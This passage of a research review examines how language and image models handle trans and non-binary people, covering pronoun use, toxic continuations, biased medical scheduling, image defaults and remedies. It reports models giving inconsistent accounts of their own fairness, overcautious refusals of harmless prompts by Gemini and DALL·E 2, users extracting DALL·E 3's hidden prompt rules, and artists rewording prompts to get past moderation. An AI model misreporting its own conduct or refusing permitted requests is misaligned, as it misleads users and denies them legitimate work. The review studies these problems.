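Earlier results from Hossain and colleagues were much worse. The open models they tested, with up to about 7 billion parameters, averaged 75.9% accuracy for "he" and "she", 34.2% for "they" and 7.7% for neopronouns. Choosing at random among the 11 pronoun sets would score about 9%, so the models did no better than chance on neopronouns. Neopronouns probably scored so low because they are scarce in the training data. In the C4 web collection, masculine pronouns were 220 times as common as the "xe" set. With 20 worked examples in the prompt, the best accuracy for neopronouns rose to 64.7%.

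The models were most accurate with non-binary pronouns when the name was unisex and least accurate when the name was clearly masculine or feminine. Names therefore affected the models' accuracy even when the pronouns were stated.

Ovalle and colleagues tested whether models keep using a person's pronouns when they continue a text, such as one that opens with a sentence about Casey, an American actor known for "their" film roles. GPT-2 used the given pronouns 82% of the time for "he" and "she", 46% for "they" and 10% for neopronouns. The figures for ChatGPT, then a few months old, were 96%, 95% and 74%. Most of the improvement for "they" had therefore happened by early 2023, at least in short passages about one person.

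### What follows a disclosed identity

The same study examined what models write after a text discloses someone's gender identity. The researchers gave GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT 19,800 prompts each, all of the form "Casey is genderfluid and", using 100 names and a range of identities. Google's Perspective software then rated the continuations for rude or disrespectful language.

The software labelled 6% of the continuations as toxic for trans and non-binary identities, and 2% for men and women. The averages hide a lot of variation:

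| Disclosed identity | Continuations labelled toxic |
|---|---|
| Man | 0.5% |
| Transgender | 3% |
| Non-binary | 3% |
| Woman | 4% |
| Genderqueer | 11% |
| Genderfluid | 16% |

"Transgender" did slightly better than "woman", so most of the gap came from less common terms. Perspective can wrongly flag harmless mentions of an identity as abuse, but Ovalle and colleagues checked 20 of the flagged texts about transgender people and agreed with 19 of the labels.

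About 99% of the models' references to genitals followed prompts naming trans or non-binary identities. The test included more of these identities than words for men and women, which explains some of the imbalance but probably not all of it. In one continuation, a genderfluid person "has a penis", although the prompt had mentioned only a name and an identity.

Continuations were usually less toxic when the text introduced someone's gender identity with "came out as" or "began to identify as" rather than "is". These models had no training as chatbots, but *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, the later study of preference tuning, suggests that such training doesn't reliably remove negative associations.

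### How assumptions about bodies become clinical mistakes

A wrong assumption about someone's body is a continuity error in a story, but in medicine it can lead to the wrong test or no test. A medical record may give a patient's gender without listing their organs. A model that infers the organs from the gender will usually be right, because most patients are cisgender, but its mistakes will be about the patients who aren't.

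| Patient | What a model might assume | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Trans woman recorded as female | She has no prostate | Never mentions prostate screening |
| Trans man recorded as male | He has no cervix | Never mentions cervical screening |
| Pregnant trans man with a severe headache | He can't be pregnant | Overlooks dangerous high blood pressure in pregnancy |
| Trans man who has never taken testosterone | He takes testosterone | Wrongly doubts a kidney test |

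The last mistake is assuming too much from the fact that the patient is trans. Genital surgery for trans women normally leaves the prostate in place, so even a record of surgery doesn't justify the assumption in the first row.

*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, as appointment schedulers. Each request described one cisgender and one transgender patient by name, age, sex assigned at birth and gender identity, and the model had to give one of them the appointment. The researchers used 100 pairs for each of eight services and presented each pair in both orders so that any bias toward the patient listed first would cancel out.

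Most of the models favoured cisgender patients for gynaecology, breast care and prostate examinations. The OpenAI and Gemini models favoured transgender patients for mental health appointments and tests for HIV and other sexually transmitted infections. But when the researchers asked directly, every model answered that both patients deserved equal treatment.

Asking for an explanation often reduced the preference in gynaecology and prostate care, but not in sexual or mental health. Adding equally urgent symptoms to both records also reduced the bias but did not remove it. In one explanation, Llama 3 70B ruled out a transvaginal ultrasound for a transgender patient on the grounds that gender-affirming care had made it unnecessary. Hirsch and colleagues point out that the international standards of care recommend offering trans people screening for cervical, ovarian and other cancers if they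 have the relevant organs.

Choosing the cisgender patient is a mistake only if both patients need the service, and birth sex and gender identity don't fully determine whether they do. Some trans men have had a hysterectomy, so a cisgender woman is somewhat more likely to have a uterus. A model that picked the likelier patient would always choose her, however small the difference. This is the earlier problem of treating "nearly all" as "all", but here a patient could wait longer because of it. The forced choice didn't allow the model to ask which organs each patient has, as a sensible scheduler would.

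In *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models*, Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues (2025) gave four models 38 prompts, most of them in pairs with and without an identity term. One prompt asked whether a common estimate of kidney function is accurate in "a trans man", and its pair asked the same about "a man". Medically trained reviewers read the complete answers and, depending on the model, judged 43% to 62% of them inappropriate when the prompt mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity and 47% to 65% when it didn't.

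The models were therefore unreliable for everyone, and naming an identity didn't raise the overall error rate. Inaccuracy was generally the most common fault. But the reviewers found more severe bias in the answers about LGBTQIA+ patients, which an error count doesn't measure. The study had only 17 pairs, covering gay, bisexual, asexual and intersex patients as well as trans ones, so it can't give a useful error rate for trans patients alone. Chang and colleagues also describe a larger study of emergency cases, in which models recommended mental health care for LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as was clinically appropriate.

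Older clinical models show how a model can learn a misleading association from a rare word. *What Do You See in this Patient?* (2021) tested three models that predict a patient's risk of dying from hospital notes. All three predicted a lower risk when the note described the patient as transgender. The training data contained only seven such cases, mostly relatively young patients, so the models had probably learned to associate the word with youth. They could then underestimate the risk for an older trans patient.

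*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) reproduces a model's good answer to a question about screening for a trans man. The answer recommends cervical screening if he has a cervix and breast screening if he has breast tissue, basing the advice on anatomy rather than identity. The question said that the man was transgender, so the model didn't have to infer it, and one answer doesn't show how often models get this right.

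Hirsch and colleagues and Chang and colleagues also made trans status explicit, so their results don't show whether a model would infer it. Researchers could test this with three versions of the same note, describing the patient as "a woman", "a man" or "a trans man" who is 30 weeks pregnant and has a severe headache. Doctors would check whether each answer recommends an urgent blood pressure check. They would also record whether the model calls the man "she" or dismisses the pregnancy as an error in the record.

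### Testing the same cues in pictures

Some image studies have included implicit cues. One of Ungless and colleagues' templates uses the pronoun "xyr", and one of Vonderhaar and colleagues' prompts includes a Pride parade. Neither study shows whether an image model can infer that a particular person is trans.

A matched-prompt experiment could test this, provided that the cue is something a picture can show. Pregnancy is a good choice:

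| Prompt | What it tests |
|---|---|
| "A man on a park bench" | The default |
| "A pregnant man on a park bench" | Whether the model follows the cue |
| "A pregnant woman on a park bench" | Whether the model can depict pregnancy at all |
| "A pregnant transgender man on a park bench" | Whether naming the identity changes the result |
| "A man with a large stomach on a park bench" | Whether the model merely makes the man heavier |

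Researchers would generate about 300 pictures for each of the five prompts, using the same starting noise across prompts. People who hadn't seen the prompts would then record whether each figure looks like a man and whether the figure looks pregnant. If the second prompt produced a pregnant woman, the cue would have overridden the word "man", and if it produced a man who isn't pregnant, the cue would have had no effect. With 300 pictures, the margin of error for each percentage would be at most about six points.

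A suitable control for a cue that leaves no visible trace, such as "a woman who transitioned in her twenties", is "a woman who changed careers in her twenties". If both prompts change the picture equally, the change probably comes from simply adding words. If only the first gives the woman a heavier jaw or a flag, the cue has affected the picture, though perhaps through a stereotype. Researchers testing a commercial product would also need to save the rewritten prompt that reaches the image model, because rewriting might delete "transitioned" or replace it with "transgender".

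## Remedies, and what users want

A remedy could change what a model produces for "a woman", what it produces for "a transgender woman", or both. Researchers who have asked trans and non-binary people what they want have mostly focused on prompts that name an identity. AI companies have focused on prompts that leave details out, and their published measures address race and the balance of men and women.

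### Seven ways to handle an identity term

Ungless and colleagues followed their image tests with a survey of 35 people who don't identify as cisgender. All but two could think of ways image models might harm people like them, most often in marketing, education or art. The respondents then rated seven ways a model could respond when a prompt names a non-cisgender identity.

| What the model does | How respondents rated it |
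|---|---|
| Generates the image as it does now | Fairly unsatisfactory, though some preferred it |
| Ignores the non-cisgender term | Very unpopular |
| Generates the image and warns that it may be offensive | Very unpopular on average, but somewhat satisfactory to a minority |
| Ignores all gender identity terms | Very unpopular |
| Learns from additional images of non-cisgender people | By far the most satisfactory |
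| Ignores the non-cisgender term but adds a flag, pin or symbol | Very unpopular |
| Ignores the non-cisgender term and tells the user so | Very unpopular |

Respondents rejected the idea that models should ignore the word "transgender", even though a trans woman would then get the same portraits as any other woman, and the older models would have produced less of the nudity that came with the word. In longer interviews with four of the respondents, the concern came up that such rules would erase their community. The interviewees also disliked warnings, because a warning could lead people to associate the community with offensiveness.

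The winning option was the only one that promised better pictures of non-cisgender people. That wording probably helped it, and its win is unsurprising. The low ratings for the shortcuts are more informative, since several of them would have been easy to build.

None of the seven options covers a prompt like "a woman", so the survey doesn't show whether respondents would want trans women to appear when a prompt doesn't specify gender identity.

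The sample was also narrow. Ungless and colleagues recruited through social media and Queer in AI, a community group. Everyone who answered knew something about AI, 30 of the 35 were white, and nearly all lived in North America, Europe or Australia. None of the four interviewees was a trans woman, although trans women had fared badly in the images. Ungless and colleagues add that people who know the technology may suggest only what they think is feasible.

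### More training images

In the invented collection of a million captioned photographs, 2,000 captions mentioned that someone was trans, and only 400 of those photographs showed everyday scenes. If the developer added 1,600 photographs of trans people at work or at home, with captions that said they were trans, everyday scenes would rise from 20% to 56% of the photographs with such captions. This would enlarge the collection by only 0.16%, and it could greatly improve the response to "a transgender woman".

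Adding photographs whose captions mention trans status would barely change the images a model produces for the prompt "a woman", because the model learns that default from photographs whose captions don't mention it.

Respondents doubted that anyone could collect a representative set of images, and some worried about the safety of a labelled dataset of marginalised people. A few feared that someone would use such data to build a system for recognising trans people. Ungless and colleagues released their own generated images only on request, because pictures labelled by identity could help to train such a system. A developer could pay people who agree to be photographed and labelled, but others could still use the resulting software on people who never consented, and it could harm them even if it were inaccurate.

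Ungless and colleagues suggest that the community should lead the selection and labelling of images, and that researchers should look for methods that need less data. They tested neither proposal. In the nearest precedent, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images when it prepared the training data for DALL·E 3. The filters had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, and OpenAI says that loosening them reduced the model's bias against generating women. This suggests that changing the data can shift a default, at least for women.

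### Rewriting the prompt

Rewriting prompts takes less work than collecting images because the developer doesn't have to retrain the image model. In July 2022, OpenAI introduced a measure of this kind for DALL·E 2 that applied to prompts describing a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. The announcement doesn't give the starting rate, so the increase could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. It doesn't explain the method either, but a spokesperson told New Scientist that the system modified users' prompts.

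In October 2023, OpenAI openly described how it rewrote prompts for DALL·E 3. ChatGPT expanded short requests into detailed ones and sent those to the image model. In an early trial, the people in the images were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to describe a wider range of people.

Users soon found the instructions. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, quotes a rule that told ChatGPT to include "DESCENT and GENDER" for each person. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* describes a similar rule. *ChatGPT image bias*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), reports that a version of the instructions extracted in December 2023 gave different ancestries "EQUAL probability", and that this rule was gone a month later.

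OpenAI acknowledges that rewriting a prompt can change its meaning, introduce new biases and go against what the user wanted. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human characteristics to things that weren't human. The model also applied one person's description to another. When a prompt specified an Asian guitarist next to a violinist of no stated race, it tended to make the violinist Asian too.

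OpenAI also gave up some of the benefit for speed. It scored several configurations on how well they rewrote prompts, though the scores are only meaningful relative to each other. The best configuration scored 77.1, the untuned one 60.8, and the one OpenAI released 64.0. The better configurations passed each prompt through a second language model, which would have made users wait longer.

Automatic prompt rewriting most hurts users who want a specific image. Popular AI describes a study in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce target images. They did better with DALL·E 3 than with DALL·E 2, but automatic rewriting removed 58% of that advantage. The figure covers all rewriting, not just the addition of demographic details.

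Rewriting prompts to counter the cisgender default can only work as well as the model's handling of explicit prompts. If a system changed "a woman" to "a transgender woman" in one request out of 100, the image model would respond as it does to any other prompt containing "transgender", so users of the older models would occasionally have received unrequested nudity or a flag. This is a reason to improve how models respond to explicit prompts first.

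### Google's pause

In February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini app that could generate pictures of people, and had to stop it generating people three weeks later. Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, writes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people.

He gives two causes for the failure. The tuning didn't allow for prompts that should clearly not produce a range, such as those about particular historical settings. The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive. He doesn't say whether the tuning involved rewriting prompts.

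Most of the public argument was about the historical pictures, but the excess caution may be more relevant here. DALL·E 2 had already blocked some innocuous prompts containing "transgender", and making a model more careful about identity in general could easily cause more such refusals.

The pause had ended by August 2025. When *Image editing in Gemini just got a major upgrade* (Sharon and Brichtova, 2025) announced a new model that month, Google was advertising the app with generated pictures of people, including a woman dressed as a bullfighter.

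### Whether these measures covered gender identity

None of these accounts mentions trans or non-binary people. OpenAI writes about race and gender. Raghavan writes that users may not want people of only one ethnicity "(or any other characteristic)", which could include gender identity, but he gives no such example.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) shows what the company meant by gender when it tested the successor to DALL·E 3. The results have two categories, male and female. For prompts that described one person, such as "a doctor", 86% of the people from DALL·E 3 were male, compared with 79% from the new model. (OpenAI had described the people in its early DALL·E 3 trial as mostly female. The prompts were different, which may explain the contrast.)

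OpenAI tracks progress with two measures that would work poorly for a small group. The first is the share of prompts that produce more than one category in 20 attempts, and the second is Shannon entropy, which is 0 when everyone falls into one category and 1 when the categories are equally common. OpenAI wants both to rise. Suppose a classifier could somehow tell trans people from cisgender people, and a model made exactly 1% of people trans. Only 18% of prompts would produce both categories in 20 attempts (1 − 0.99^20), and the entropy would be 0.08. A proportional model would therefore score poorly on both measures, and the developer could improve its scores only by making trans people more common than they are in the population.

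OpenAI has since published less on the subject. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, released in September, report how well the company blocks prohibited images. Neither includes a test of how the models represent different groups. When Balestri tested earlier OpenAI and Google models in January 2026, software classified over 96% of the faces as white. If either company was still diversifying such prompts, the effect was small.

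Anyone with a developer account could check part of this. Popular AI reports that one of OpenAI's programming interfaces still revises image prompts automatically and returns the revised text. A researcher could submit "a woman at a corporate event" 300 times and search the revisions for "transgender", "trans" and "cisgender". If the system added a trans identity in 1% of requests, the search would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Unlike an audit of the pictures, this wouldn't require anyone to guess gender identity from appearance.

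### Settings and questions

Respondents to the survey by Ungless and colleagues also proposed a remedy that wasn't on the list, letting users customise images. Customisation could help people whose communities are too small to supply much training data. Interviewees hoped to make pictures that affirmed their gender, including pictures of themselves closer to their own sense of who they are. Ungless and colleagues acknowledge that the same control would also help people make abusive images.

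OpenAI points users who dislike a default to personalisation settings and more explicit prompts. The company says that ChatGPT Images 2.5 lets users change an image's setting or style while keeping more of its details. A user who asks for "a transgender woman" and gets a caricature can therefore describe a face in ordinary words and keep correcting it. This helps someone who already knows what she wants, but it takes work that a user who wants a cisgender woman doesn't have to do.

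Because people's preferences about diversity differ, Taylor and colleagues suggest that a system could ask a clarifying question before it generates images of people. Unlike settings or rewriting, this would both present the choice to users who would never have thought of it and leave the decision to them. Presenting the choice is necessary to address Gillespie's reply to the "just ask" argument.

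Much would depend on how the question is worded. "Should she be cisgender or transgender?" would puzzle many users and turn every request for a picture into a conversation about gender identity. "Is there anything you'd like to specify about her?" is less intrusive, but most people would probably say no and get the default. A system could ask only when the mix of people matters, such as in a set of 20 portraits for a company brochure. Taylor and colleagues suggest the idea in one sentence but didn't test it, so nobody knows how often users would answer or what they would choose.

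### What queer artists did with the tools

Taylor and colleagues observed what people do when the defaults don't suit them. They gave 13 queer artists in the United States access to GPT-4 and DALL-E 3 for five weeks, recorded their prompts and held weekly discussions. The artists tried to generate an image 2,092 times, and the moderation system rejected 401 of those attempts.

The artists often tried the same prompt again, since the moderation system could accept a prompt it had blocked earlier. Prompts that they used more than once accounted for 1,499 of the 2,092 attempts. They also refined their prompts. One artist asked GPT-4 for a queer poem and got lines about "hidden love", so she asked for a version without shame, and then for one without moral judgment. Others reworded requests that the moderation system had blocked. Seven of the 13 used the two models together, for instance by having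 GPT-4 write a longer prompt for DALL-E 3. One of them did this for seven rounds and still couldn't get the asymmetrical, unpolished pictures they wanted.

The artist whose 24 prompts for "intimacy" had produced no same-sex couples said, "We have to work to adjust the prompts to be seen." Naming the group didn't solve the problem, since DALL-E 3 mostly returned thin, young people with rainbow clothing or badges for "a queer person".

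Some identity words may also have made a refusal more likely. Taylor and colleagues compared the words in accepted and rejected prompts. They found "lgbtqia", "multigender" and "female" among the 40 words most strongly associated with rejection, and "male" among the 40 most associated with acceptance. They don't treat this as an audit of the moderation system. They counted every repeat of a prompt, so one artist who kept resubmitting the same prompt could have put a rare word on the list.

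An artist in the study also complained about too much diversity. She wanted pictures critical of the police, but most of the officers she got were women of colour, and she felt that the system was using their identity "almost [as] a form of propaganda". Trans people could object in the same way to a trans woman being added to an advertisement or a recruitment poster.

Taylor and colleagues don't separate trans artists from the others, and many of the 13 artists were more interested in breaking the models than in using them. So their persistence is a poor guide to what an ordinary user would put up with.

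### What larger groups prefer

The largest experiment on preferences supports realism, but only for men and women. Richter and colleagues recruited 719 Americans who matched the population in age, sex and ethnicity. Participants first estimated the proportion of men or women in six groups: chief executives, firefighters, nurses, "kindergartners" (apparently kindergarten teachers), thieves and terrorists. Nine unrelated questions disguised the study's purpose. Each participant then saw 11 AI-generated images of one group and chose the most appropriate mix. Each image showed ten people, and the number of women ranged from zero to ten.

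| Mix that participants chose | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Exactly what they believed the real mix to be | 26% |
| Only the usual gender, though they believed the group was mixed | 14% |
| Fewer of the usual gender than of the other | 12% |
| Equal numbers | 5% |

Most of the others kept the usual gender in the majority, at close to their own estimate of its real share. Women and men answered similarly, as did people with more and less sexist attitudes. The preference for realism wasn't strict, however. Participants believed that about 80% of chief executives were men, but on average they wanted the share in the pictures to be about 14 percentage points lower.

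Richter and colleagues didn't ask about trans or non-binary people, and they left 18 participants out of one analysis for not describing themselves as male or female. Their method also couldn't easily include a group that makes up 1% of the population, because a picture of ten people must either leave the group out or show one member, which makes the group ten times too common.

It is also uncertain how the preference would apply to gender identity. Participants wanted pictures to match what they *believed*, so someone who thinks one American in 20 is trans might want one in 20 of the people pictured to be trans. The 14% who wanted only typical members of a group might prefer no trans people at all. Repeating the experiment with 100 small portraits, and asking participants how common trans people are, could test both possibilities.

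*I don't see myself represented here at all* (Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan, 2024) compared people's expectations with a model's output. The researchers showed 133 online participants 50 images that Stable Diffusion 2.1 had generated for "a front-facing photo of a person". Each participant picked 20 and ranked them from most to least like what they had expected. The researchers separately ranked the 50 images by how closely each resembled the rest.

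The two rankings differed. The image that participants placed in the top two rows most often was only the 40th most typical of the 50. Thirty-nine of the 133 participants judged the third most typical image to be the least like their expectations among the 20 they had picked. But no image was a clear favourite, since the most popular one took first place only 14 times. Participants could also choose only from what Stable Diffusion had produced, and nobody asked them whether they had expected to see anyone trans or non-binary.

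Ghosh and colleagues interviewed 14 people, three of them non-binary, about images generated for "a person of nonbinary gender". One interviewee called the figures "women-lite". Another saw feminine faces with masculine features laid over them. A comparison of the images supported these descriptions. The non-binary figures scored 0.64 to 0.78 for similarity to the model's women and 0.38 to 0.46 for similarity to its men. In the Flux model that Vonderhaar and colleagues tested, the figures classified as non-binary were nearly all masculine-looking people in feminine clothes. The two models produced different stereotypes, and both left out most non-binary people.

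Several interviewees from other minorities asked for very little. A man from a city in India accepted that most of the pictures would show rural people, but had hoped to recognise himself in one or two out of 50. An Indigenous woman from Bangladesh said of her community, "We're small but we're there." A trans person who hoped for one or two pictures out of 50 could often be disappointed even by a model that showed trans people in proportion to their share of the population. If that share were 1%, 61% of batches of 50 would include no trans people.

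### Statistical alignment in 100 portraits and 100 stories

Suppose a developer took the preference that Richter and colleagues found and applied it to gender identity, with a base rate of 1%.

| | 100 portraits | 100 stories with two characters each |
|---|---|---|
| People depicted | 100 | 200 |
| Trans people, on average | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of no trans people | 37% | 13% |
| What the audience would notice | Usually nothing, unless a caption mentions it | Any trans characters whom the text identifies |

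For portraits, the target means little, because the hundredth woman could look like the other 99. A developer can instead match the range of appearance in the population, including androgynous faces, tall women and men with soft features. The portraits would then include people who look unconventional, most of whom would be cisgender.

A program could meet the target for stories by drawing a number from 1 to 100 for each character before writing and making the character trans if it drew a 1. If the prompt specifies only that a character is trans, a language model is likely to write about discrimination or transition, so the program would also have to instruct the model to keep to the plot the user asked for and mention in passing that the character is trans. A company that sells to the US government would have to consider whether the 2025 executive order required it to disclose this.

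The number of trans characters should also vary with the subject. By Herman and Flores's estimates, 100 two-character stories about American high-school students would include six or seven trans characters, while 100 about pensioners would usually include one or none. At a flat rate of 1% of characters, someone who requested one such story a week would meet a trans character about once a year.
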